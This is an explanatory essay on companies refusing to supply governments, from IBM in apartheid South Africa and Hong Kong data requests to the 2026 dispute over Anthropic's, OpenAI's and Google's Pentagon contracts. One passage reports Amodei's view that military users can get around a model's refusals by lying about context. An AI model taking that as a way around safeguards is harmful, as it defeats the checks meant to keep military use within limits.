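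Drug makers could sue to get their products back from prisons, but Polaroid had no use for film already in people's passbooks. Its film stayed out of the passbook system only when the company left the South African market, and even then Polaroid could control only its own direct sales.

*The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of Polaroid's experiment in South Africa, concludes that trying to reform the country by staying there proved futile. But it also credits Polaroid with making other American companies question their presence there, and with inspiring the student campaigns for divestment and the Sullivan Principles, a 1977 code under which American employers promised to treat South African workers as they would treat Americans.

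### Computers for the police and the army

Computers looked like a much better target than film. South Africa had almost no computer industry, and IBM held nearly half the market. A South African business analyst warned in 1978 that computers were a sector "through which a stranglehold can be applied on the whole economy."

The United Nations made its arms embargo on South Africa mandatory in November 1977. In February 1978, the Carter administration went further and banned all American exports, direct or indirect, to the South African police and military. An exporter broke the rule if it knew, or had reason to know, that its goods would reach either force.

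At first, Britain still treated computers as normal trade, and its largest computer maker, ICL, sold to the South African police. In 1978, about 2,000 ICL workers went on strike over those sales. ICL had also won the contract to run the passbook system for Black South Africans, a contract IBM had reportedly bid for. IBM's machines ran the population registry for everyone else, which held details on seven million people.

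Conrad (1982), in *Computers are the key to monitoring apartheid*, describes several ways around the American ban:

- American companies supplied parts made outside the United States. An industry analyst estimated that their overseas subsidiaries made more than 70 percent of the American computer equipment sold in South Africa.
- American parts arrived inside other countries' products. In 1978, the South African police received nine disk drives made by Control Data, an American company, as part of an ICL system assembled in Britain.
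- Local companies took over the maintenance of military computers.
- The State Tender Board, which bought for several departments at once, could hide which of them would use a machine.

In a 1979 cable that Conrad quotes, an American embassy official told the secretary of state that most American firms had kept selling "by shifting to non-U.S. sources for components."

Conrad worked for a Quaker organization that campaigned against these sales, and some of the campaign's claims rested on weaker evidence than the cable. Because a South African catalog listed IBM's law enforcement software, he suggested that IBM had supplied it to the police. IBM denied selling it there. The police mostly used ICL machines, which could hardly have run it, so the denial was probably true.

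In *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* (1979), Mehlman and Milch examined the law and found that US export controls had largely stopped direct shipments of major military equipment, but that South African security forces could still get substantial logistical support from American sources.

In March 1982, the Reagan administration loosened the controls. South African security forces could now buy foreign systems with no more than 20 percent American components, and most government departments could expect approval to buy computers unless they would use them to enforce apartheid. In 1986, Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The act put into law the ban on computers for the police, the military and other agencies that enforced apartheid.

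A year later, GAO's *Status Report on Implementation of the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act* (1987) assessed how well the government was enforcing the act. The Commerce Department sent officers to check that exported computers were where they were supposed to be, and 27 percent of its checks worldwide in fiscal year 1987 were in South Africa. An officer could see whether a machine had moved, but enforcement officials admitted that the checks would not detect the police or army using it remotely through a modem. Microsoft and Amazon now have a similar problem with cloud customers.

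### IBM sells its subsidiary

IBM announced in October 1986 that it would leave South Africa, one day after General Motors made the same announcement. Its business there was still profitable but accounted for less than 1 percent of its $50 billion in annual sales. Its chairman, John Akers, blamed the deteriorating political and economic situation and did not mention racial policy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM to End Its Presence in S. Africa*, he also said he wanted to act "before our freedom of action is further limited." The company's South African manager, Jack Clarke, later said IBM left because senior management was spending too much time defending the business to Congress and the public.

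The buyer was a new company set up to benefit IBM's employees in South Africa, with Clarke in charge. It would keep selling and servicing IBM machines, and IBM lent it money. Multinational Monitor's *Keeping the Profit in Apartheid* (1987) reported that IBM was negotiating a renewable three-year contract to supply products and a five-year one for spare parts, with possible access to future technology.

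The magazine also argued that the sale would free IBM from the ban on supplying the police and military. This was only partly right, because the American rule covered indirect deliveries, so IBM still could not knowingly ship machines meant for the police. But the new company was South African and could sell other manufacturers' machines to anyone.

Campaigners had spent 15 years pressing IBM to leave South Africa, and they immediately saw the weakness in its withdrawal. Randall Robinson of TransAfrica, an American lobby group, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "not as clean a break as it should be." In 1988, church groups and other shareholders proposed that IBM stop supplying its former subsidiary, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the company opposed them.

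The new company did well. It merged with a local firm that sold mainframes made by Hitachi of Japan, partly to repay IBM's loan. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, expected the combined business to have about 70 percent of the South African market. The subsidiary had been a $200-million-a-year business when IBM sold it, and Tech Monitor expected IBM to ship $300 million of equipment to the country in what was supposed to be the last year of the supply contract.

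IBM reportedly planned to let the contract lapse because Dade County, Florida, was about to buy a large amount of computer equipment and kept a blacklist of companies that sold in South Africa. Hitachi promised not to increase its exports to fill the gap, but most observers doubted the promise. It isn't clear that there was ever a gap. IBM's successor was still the sole supplier of IBM products in South Africa when IBM later bought 24 percent of it for $32.7 million, with an option to take control, according to Tech Monitor.

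In November 1986, Kodak closed its South African business, laid off 466 employees and withdrew its products from the market, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak to Pull Out of S. Africa, Cut Off Sales* reported. Of the four large American companies that announced departures that winter, only Kodak stopped supplying the country. General Motors planned to keep sending car kits, and Coca-Cola planned to keep sending syrup.

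### What South Africa went without

A research group that tracked American companies in South Africa counted 49 that sold or announced plans to sell their operations there in 1986, ten more than the year before (Los Angeles Times, 1987). By September 1988, 162 American firms had cut or reduced their ties to the country since Congress passed its sanctions (Bates, *Business as Usual with Pretoria*, 1988). Many of them still sold there through licenses or distributors.

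Foreign competitors also gained. Japan overtook the United States as South Africa's largest trading partner in 1987, with $4.27 billion in trade. Japan's government forbade direct investment in South Africa, but a South African-owned company built Toyotas from imported kits and became South Africa's largest car maker. The GAO cited a Commerce Department finding that South African computer customers had turned to other suppliers because of American export controls, and that the American share of this fast-growing market had fallen.

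South Africa therefore never ran out of computers. The boycott probably raised prices and made some purchases slower and more secretive, but nobody has measured how much this hampered the police. The police destroyed most of their records around 1992, including computer files on individuals. Interviews in 2004 with about two dozen people who had worked in South African government and the computer industry suggest that computers mattered less to repression than campaigners thought. Computers helped officials enter and correct population records but did little for enforcement. The police learned about activists mainly through informants, detention and torture.

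Even a successful effort to deny South Africa computers would therefore have helped Black South Africans less than campaigners hoped. The campaign did better at changing American law and making it embarrassing to do business in South Africa. Apartheid ended in the early 1990s after decades of resistance inside the country and many kinds of pressure from abroad, and there is no good way to isolate the computer companies' role.

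### Hong Kong, July 2020

Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on June 30, 2020. It punished subversion, secession and foreign interference with up to life in prison. It also let the authorities demand user information from internet companies, with a fine of up to HK$100,000 and a year in prison for refusing.

Telegram, a messaging service that protesters had used heavily since 2019, was the first company to say it would not cooperate. On July 6, the government published rules for applying the law. Global Voices' *Tech giants halt data requests* (2020) lists WhatsApp, Facebook, Google, Twitter, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Zoom among the companies that followed Telegram. As with facial recognition the month before, nothing suggests that the companies had an agreement.

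Most of the companies described their refusal as a pause while they reviewed the law. Apple said it was still assessing the law and would wait for guidance from the US government (McGregor, 2020, *How Hong Kong's new security law is already throttling its open Internet*). TikTok, which is Chinese-owned, left the Hong Kong market.

The effect of the pause appears in the companies' transparency reports, which list government requests and how often each company complied. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong govt made 1400 requests for user data* (2021) collected the figures for the year before the law, and later articles added those for the six months after it.

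| Company | Requests that produced data, July 2019 to June 2020 | Requests that produced data, July to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 146 of 183 | 3 of 43 |
| Facebook | 174 of 503 | 0 of 202 |
| Twitter | 0 of 13 | 0 of 1 |

Twitter had never handed over data to Hong Kong, so its announcement did not change its practice. Telegram said it had never done so either, but it publishes no figures. Google and Facebook changed their behavior. Facebook had met 24 percent of requests in the first half of 2020, already its lowest rate since 2015. Hong Kong Free Press' *Facebook refused all 202 Hong Kong govt user data requests* (2021) reported that it then refused every request, including an emergency one. Apple and Microsoft had not yet published figures for the second half of 2020 when the press compared the companies in September 2021.

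Google made three exceptions to its refusal to cooperate with Hong Kong authorities' requests for user data. One involved a credible threat to someone's life, and the other two involved human trafficking and came with search warrants signed by a magistrate. Google did not hand over the contents of any messages. None of the three requests went through the US Justice Department under a legal assistance treaty. Google had told the police in August 2020 to use that route, which could take weeks or months, according to Elegant (2020), in *Google is not cooperating with user data requests from Hong Kong authorities*.

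Hong Kong Free Press' *Google handed user data to Hong Kong authorities despite pledge* (2021) treated the disclosures as a reversal. Google replied that its global policy exempted emergencies from the treaty and that it still sent most requests, including any under the security law, through diplomatic channels. It did not really explain the trafficking cases. Google was now refusing requests selectively, which protects political suspects only as long as it can tell from the paperwork what a case is about.

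A total refusal like Facebook's does not require that judgment, but it denies the police evidence about traffickers and thieves as well as protesters. Many of the requests made before the law took effect may have concerned credit card fraud or stolen phones. Apple's largest categories of requests concerned particular devices and financial records.

### How Hong Kong responded

Hong Kong does not seem to have prosecuted any of the companies for refusing. Asked whether Facebook might be breaking the law, the police said only that they would request information when an investigation needed it. The authorities could also use public posts without the companies' help. Prosecutors had often used Facebook messages and posts in cases from the 2019 protests, and a court denied bail to one of 47 democrats charged under the security law after the prosecutor cited a public statement on his page.

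A week after Google told the police to use Hong Kong's legal assistance agreement with the United States, China announced that Hong Kong was suspending the agreement in retaliation for the United States ending three others with the city.

The government also made more requests to take content down. *Google denies Hong Kong police request to remove seditious film* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023) reports that it asked Google to remove 57 items in 2019, 122 in 2020 and 330 in 2022, when nearly 71 percent came from the police. The companies had made no promises about such requests, and Google refused some and granted others. It would not adjust search results so that China's national anthem appeared above a protest song, according to *Hong Kong asked Google to remove 183 items* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023), and the government ended up working on its own search rankings. In the first half of 2021,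 Google complied with police removal requests on three occasions, involving a Gmail account, a Google Drive account and a blog.

In 2021, Hong Kong proposed a law against doxxing, the malicious publication of private information. The bill gave the privacy commissioner power to demand information from anyone and exposed the local staff of foreign internet companies to arrest. An industry group whose members included Google, Facebook and Twitter warned in July that companies might have to stop investing or offering services in the city. The legislature passed the law that autumn, and the big American platforms stayed.

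That threat was a bargaining boycott, and it failed. The data refusal of 2020 had a more modest aim and was more successful. Facebook and Google kept most of their users' records out of Hong Kong police files for at least six months afterward, and the police could not get those records from another supplier.

### Russia from 2022: the law and the companies

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The same day, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a license to sell Russia chips, computers, telecommunications equipment and other advanced technology, and that it would refuse most applications. The rule also covered many goods that foreign factories made with American technology. The European Union, Britain and Japan adopted similar controls. Sanctions also cut major Russian banks off from most Western suppliers.

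These measures did not at first prohibit selling ordinary business software to most Russian customers, but the companies chose to go further. On March 2, after a public appeal from Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, Oracle said it had suspended all operations in Russia, and SAP, the German maker of business software, paused its sales. Cisco, which makes network equipment, stopped doing business there on March 3. Microsoft suspended new sales on March 4 and said it was coordinating with the American, British and European governments.

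Microsoft had stopped only new sales, so its existing corporate customers kept their cloud services for about two more years. It moved to cut them off in March 2024, after the European Union's December 2023 ban on supplying business management and industrial design software to Russian companies and the Russian government. Amazon's cloud division stopped accepting new Russian customers in March 2022 but said it already had a policy of not doing business with the Russian government, so it had no government customer to drop, as was the case for Microsoft with the American police in 2020.

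Counts of the companies that left Russia vary widely with the definition of leaving. A team at Yale's School of Management counted more than 1,000 companies that had announced they would cut back in Russia by more than the sanctions required. Two business school professors in Switzerland, Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, counted companies that had disposed of a Russian subsidiary. Of about 1,400 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries with subsidiaries there, fewer than 9 percent had done so by late November 2022. The Yale team disputed their work, but both counts can be roughly right, because a company could stop selling and still own its Russian office. A software maker's customers are affected mainly when it stops sales and support, whereas for a factory owner the sale of the factory matters more. Even then, the new owner may carry on as before, as with IBM in South Africa.

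### How Russia replaced them

Russia made it easier to do without the companies' cooperation. In March 2022, the government legalized parallel imports, which let traders bring in branded goods through third countries without the brand owner's consent. The list of permitted brands included Apple and Samsung. The government also set compensation for using patents from "unfriendly" countries without permission at zero, and the economy ministry proposed dropping penalties for using unlicensed software from suppliers that had left. Software is unusually easy to use without the supplier's cooperation, since an unlicensed copy of Windows works the same as a licensed one. However, the copy loses the supplier's support, and cloud services cannot be copied.

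President Vladimir Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure by January 1, 2025. This gave Russian developers a protected market. The maker of Astra Linux, an operating system that Russian government agencies and the military use, listed its shares in Moscow in October 2023. Chinese brands took over most of Russia's smartphone market.

Companies that wanted to leave Russia faced penalties. Sales by owners from countries the government called unfriendly required its approval, a discount of at least half the market value, and a payment to the state budget. Authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy in 2022.

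Nobody seems to have published a good measure of how the departures affected Russian government systems, and Russia has reason to keep such problems secret. Trade figures give an indirect measure. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russian imports of goods critical to its weapons, chiefly electronics, were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Quantities may have fallen further, since Russia probably paid more for each item. This government-backed part of the boycott was the best enforced, and Russia still got most of what it had been buying.

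### What home governments contributed

In all three cases, the companies' own governments made it easier to refuse. In July 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo offered "kudos" to Google, Facebook and Twitter and said other companies should do the same, according to Fox Business' *Pompeo snubs TikTok while praising social media companies*. The US government had no reason to punish them, but a company that refuses its own government may lose contracts or face harsher penalties.

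A legal ban also protects a company from its domestic rivals. After 1978, no American computer maker could openly ship American machines to the South African police, so IBM did not have to worry that Burroughs would do so in its place. The companies needed no agreement with each other, so no one could accuse them of conspiring. This protection covered only the sales the law banned. When IBM sold its South African subsidiary, three rivals (Burroughs, Control Data and Hewlett-Packard) said that their own policies had not changed.

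Foreign competitors were harder to restrain. The 1986 act let the president limit imports from countries that took commercial advantage of American sanctions. The US Trade Representative's office was responsible for watching for this, but it had one person following all trade developments in Africa, part-time. When the GAO asked, the office did not know that the Commerce Department had already reported a loss of computer sales to foreign competitors.

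Other governments hesitated to act alone, for the same reason that companies do. In March 1988, the Irish opposition asked for a unilateral ban on computer exports to South Africa, but the minister for industry declined and required export licenses instead (Oireachtas, *Export of Computers*, 1988). By that April, Britain no longer allowed computer exports to the South African police and military, but a minister told Parliament that it would "neither prevent nor discourage" civilian ones (Hansard, 1988). Many more countries joined the 2022 controls on Russia from the start, though China did not, and the American rule on foreign-made goods applied to factories elsewhere.

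Official approval was also less reliable than it looked. The Reagan administration loosened the Carter administration's controls four years after they were imposed, saying that some had hurt American business without weakening apartheid. Much of the pressure on companies that wanted to stay in South Africa came from state and local governments. By September 1988, at least 19 American states, 70 cities and about 120 universities had voted to withdraw investments from companies doing business there. For IBM, losing a computer order from one Florida county could be a more immediate threat than any federal action.

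## The attempt at a joint refusal to the Pentagon, 2026

The American companies that stopped selling to Russia, or stopped answering requests from Hong Kong's police, had their own government's approval. In early 2026 the customer was the US government itself, which was ready to punish companies that refused. Anthropic still refused, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines. But the companies never formed a boycott. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and Google signed one two months later.

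### The Pentagon's terms

Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order on January 9 in a memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The order's 180-day deadline fell on July 8. Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," which made a supplier's own rules a reason not to buy from it. He also made suppliers easier to replace by telling officials to have the newest models running within 30 days of public release and to build systems whose parts they could swap quickly.

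Anthropic already had a contract, signed in 2025 and worth up to $200 million. Neither side has published it. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi (2026), pieced together its contents from public and private sources. By his account, it contained both red lines. Anthropic had also built a special version of Claude for classified networks, with trained refusals and classifiers (separate programs that can block or flag requests), and provided engineers to help the military use it. Nobody had complained that Claude had refused a request it should have accepted. The Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted to reopen the contract.

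By February 19, xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification, while OpenAI and Google were undecided. A senior administration official told Axios that both would agree, but people who knew the companies' thinking were much less sure. One Axios source acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of the other negotiations.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, and Amodei refused a day early. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve their reliability. He also pointed out that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other, since one was based on Anthropic being a security risk and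 the other on Claude being essential to national security.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, as Bond and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*. But the department rejected limits set by a supplier. Officials also worried that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment, though the company denied that it would.

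Mowshowitz believes that in private the two sides had agreed on most of the new contract. One remaining dispute was over the words "as appropriate," which the Pentagon wanted to attach to its promise of human oversight and which Anthropic's lawyers considered a loophole. Late in the talks, the Pentagon reportedly offered to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of public and purchased data about Americans. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei wrote to his staff that the Pentagon would have accepted Anthropic's terms if the company had deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data," which he said exactly matched the use Anthropic feared most.

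Both accounts come from Anthropic or from sources Mowshowitz does not name. If they are right, the Pentagon was prepared to accept more limits than it admitted in public, and the talks failed over purchased data rather than autonomous weapons.

### One day of agreement

On Thursday evening, hours after Amodei's refusal, Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the dispute was now "an issue for the whole industry." His main red lines were mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and he also wanted humans to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. On Friday, the day the memo became public, he told CNBC that he didn't think the Pentagon should be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act.

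For about a day, two leading AI developers publicly held the same red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* noted that if Google and others followed, the Pentagon would have great trouble replacing Claude, because few people considered xAI's Grok a full alternative.

But Altman had also told his staff that he still wanted a deal, one covering every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments," such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to give up two uses even if they were lawful, whereas Altman's wording excluded them only if they were already unlawful or unsuited to the cloud. He did not say that OpenAI would refuse a contract that lacked his conditions, or that his decision depended on what happened to Anthropic.

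Altman was also negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. He later said that OpenAI had been talking to the Pentagon for a long time and had turned down classified work that Anthropic accepted, but that things "shifted into high gear" that week (Business Today (2026)). Mowshowitz dates the start of serious bargaining to Wednesday, February 25, the day before the memo.

The deadline passed on Friday. President Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, and Altman announced that OpenAI had a deal for classified networks, all within a few hours. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had told employees the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. In announcing the deal, Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

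### What OpenAI accepted

The next day, OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The extracts allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," then list several limits.

The limit on weapons bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Where no law or policy requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. The main policy is a Pentagon directive from January 2023, and Amodei objected that Hegseth could change it on his own. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Almost all the legal opinions that Mowshowitz read contradicted this. He thought that OpenAI had a plausible argument about the weapons directive, which the contract cites by date,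 but that the directive restricted little in practice.

OpenAI's contract barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information." Anthropic had wanted protection for records that the government can buy from data brokers, and the Pentagon had refused. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that critics thought OpenAI's wording left this gap open because it covered private but not public information.

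OpenAI amended the contract on March 2. The new text forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and includes the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the change a significant improvement in the surveillance terms but wrote on X that it did not address autonomous weapons (Fortune (2026)).

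OpenAI had therefore obtained, three days after Anthropic's talks collapsed, some wording on the very subject they had collapsed over. How much it is worth depends on who interprets it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, whose comments Mowshowitz reprints, imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get around it:

- In American intelligence law, "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so searching purchased location data would not count.
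- "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time, so a single search for everyone who carried a certain phone in one part of Tulsa on one day would not count either.
- The contract says that the Pentagon "understands" the limit in a certain way, which is weaker than saying that the limit prohibits something.

Carson still thought the amendment was an improvement if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith, because intelligence agencies can currently analyze purchased data on Americans without restriction. But Anthropic had refused to rely on good faith for this kind of analysis.

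The full contract is still secret, and OpenAI employees and outside analysts called for independent lawyers to read it. Parts of it may not have been written by then. On March 4, five days after the signing, Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated," with three months set aside to settle them.

### OpenAI's reasons and Anthropic's reply

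OpenAI mainly argued that technical safeguards protect its red lines better than contract clauses do. The Pentagon would reach its models only through the cloud, so nobody could install one on a drone. OpenAI would run its own classifiers, and employees with security clearances would monitor how the military used the system. Altman said he would "rather rely on technical safeguards if I only had to pick one," in answers collected in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. He thought Anthropic had focused on specific prohibitions and may have wanted more "operational control."

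Altman also said he wanted to calm the dispute, which he feared could end with the government nationalizing an AI company or forcing one to deliver its technology. He argued for deferring to an elected government, but Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he promised not to carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. Mowshowitz could not reconcile this promise with Altman's view that it is not OpenAI's place to interpret the law.

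Amodei answered in a 1,600-word memo to his staff, written on the Friday night and leaked the following Wednesday. He estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. A model lacks information on whether a human will approve its decision, whether the people in a data set are Americans, or whether someone bought the data from a broker. Users can often get around its refusals by lying about these things. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal* also quotes him as writing that OpenAI had signed because it "cared about placating employees," while Anthropic cared about preventing abuses.

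A day after the leak, Amodei apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). His technical point still needs an answer. OpenAI's best answer is that its cleared employees can notice things a model cannot, but this works only if the military shows them enough of its classified work.

OpenAI's safeguards were less new than it suggested, since Anthropic also had its own classifiers and engineers. Anthropic thought the cloud-only rule made little difference, because a model helping to run weapons would be in the cloud anyway.

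The underlying disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI was whether technical safeguards can work without contractual ones. According to Mowshowitz, both sides in the Anthropic talks believed that once a contract allows all lawful uses, a developer cannot legally build its system to refuse a lawful request. If that is correct, a developer needs contractual permission to add such safeguards. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but it has not published the clause that grants this discretion.

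The dispute continued after the deal. The Pentagon formally confirmed Anthropic's designation on March 4, and Emil Michael, the official in charge of the talks, then wrote on X that there was no active negotiation with the company. OpenAI argued publicly against the designation. Altman conceded that the agreement had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

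While the executives negotiated, employees at Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided," which appeared on the day Amodei refused. The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They checked that signers were current employees and let them stay anonymous, which about half did.

The signers wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," a strategy that could work only "if none of us know where the others stand." In a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) reproduced, they said the letter was meant "to create shared understanding and solidarity." They hoped the leaders of both companies would "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

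Published counts differ because the number of signatures rose quickly. The figures below come from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
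|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 5:30 p.m. Pacific | more than 160 | more than 40 | more than 200 | Axios |
| February 27 | almost 400 | the rest | more than 450 | Engadget |
| February 28 | 573 | 93 | 666 | Mr Branding |
| March 10 | not given | not given | nearly 900 | Fortune |

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, published after the designation, put the total number of signers at almost a thousand. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI has fewer than 10,000, so the signers on February 28 were about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's staff and roughly 1 percent of OpenAI's. Most of Alphabet's staff do not work on AI, and the share among those who do was certainly higher.

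The letter could not bind anyone, because its signers had no authority over contracts. Its central sentence expressed a hope about what their leaders would do. Google's employees learned from the letter what OpenAI's employees thought, but the Pentagon was negotiating with executives, and a boycott required Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, each to know what the other would do.

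Knowing each other's positions would probably not have been enough for a joint refusal. Altman and Amodei had both stated theirs publicly by Friday, and OpenAI still signed that night. The companies had not promised each other that they would refuse together. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two companies never discussed what the Pentagon was offering them.

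The employees did not stop OpenAI's contract with their letter, but they had some influence on its terms. The company strengthened the surveillance language after criticism from its own staff and the public.

### Google signs in April

In late February, more than 100 Google employees wrote to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, asking for the same red lines as Anthropic's (The Decoder). Dean had posted on X that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, and in 2018 he had signed a public pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

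On March 9, Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Dean and other AI researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a brief supporting the challenge in a personal capacity. Microsoft filed its own brief as a company, but Google did not.

The New York Times reported on March 18 that some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven in 2018. Google employees' support for Anthropic added to the worry that the company might pull out again. Google's unilateral refusal in 2018 had thus made it a less attractive substitute supplier, at least for a while.

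Google quietly refused some military work the same month Anthropic did. Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew on February 11 from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after its entry had advanced. Internal records referred to an ethics review, but Google told the government that it lacked resources. A company that gives a false or incomplete reason for refusing keeps its product out of a weapon without annoying the customer, but its refusal can't encourage other companies to refuse.

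In April, as Google neared a deal for classified work, more than 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that at least 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it openly. The signatories asked for more than Anthropic had, arguing that the only way for Google to avoid harmful uses was to "reject any classified workloads."

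Google signed on Monday, April 27, and its employees found out from the news. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in an internal newsletter from Kent Walker, the president of global affairs. He supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI." There had been no such consensus in February, but OpenAI and xAI had since accepted lawful use as the standard, so Google could now present it as normal practice.

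Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful governmental purpose," according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. It says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Bullock explained that "should not," unlike "shall not," imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

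| | Anthropic's position in February | OpenAI, as amended March 2 | Google, April 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, including analysis of data acquired in bulk | No intentional surveillance or deliberate tracking, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate oversight |
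| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with current models | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not" be used for them without appropriate oversight |
| Technical safeguards | Under negotiation when talks ended | OpenAI says it controls them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| What is public | Statements and leaks | Extracts chosen by OpenAI | Passages quoted in the press |

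Altman had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to everyone. Google's terms were weaker, so OpenAI's agreement did not set a minimum for the companies that followed. It is unknown whether Google asked for the same protections.

Google's defenders could cite Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. After Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, he argued that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google needed to work with governments. Google would still weigh whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. But under a lawful-use contract, it may not know which uses to weigh.

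### Alex Turner's account

The fullest description of the campaign inside Google is one participant's account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, which Alex Turner published in July. Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind on June 9. He quotes private conversations only with permission, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of them.

After federal officers shot and killed two people in January, Turner first tried to get Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He then turned to the Pentagon negotiations. He thought Pichai would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit but might care about losing a few people who were hard to replace. He settled on Dean, who then co-led Google's Gemini models, and gathered about 250 signatures for a letter to him. He also got several senior employees to signal that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

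Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It would have forbidden the use of Google's AI in systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control, with a neutral auditor to check compliance. It would also have barred turning bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A seven-member review body would advise on military contracts, and if executives overrode its advice, Google would have to tell all its AI employees in a yearly report. If a customer demanded "all lawful use," Google would ask to see the legal memos explaining why the customer's intended uses were lawful.

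Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17 and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1, Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees assess the proposal. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked it but expected a reply to take months. Turner says senior managers had assured him throughout March that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal.

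Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to resign, and he infers from its lack of binding limits that Dean never made the threat. This inference is weak because a failed threat would not show in the contract, and a successful one would more likely have led Google to abandon the deal than to sign a better one. The Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic for insisting on binding limits, and Turner admits that it would have rejected his proposal.

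Turner also criticizes people outside the company. On February 25 he was at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee is led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and longtime campaigner against autonomous weapons. Russell told the audience that the group would probably poll its members on a statement defending Anthropic's right to refuse. A show of hands was almost unanimous, but the group neither held the poll nor issued a statement. Turner says its interim director gave him several reasons, including that it needed more time and that Anthropic had by then made its own statement.

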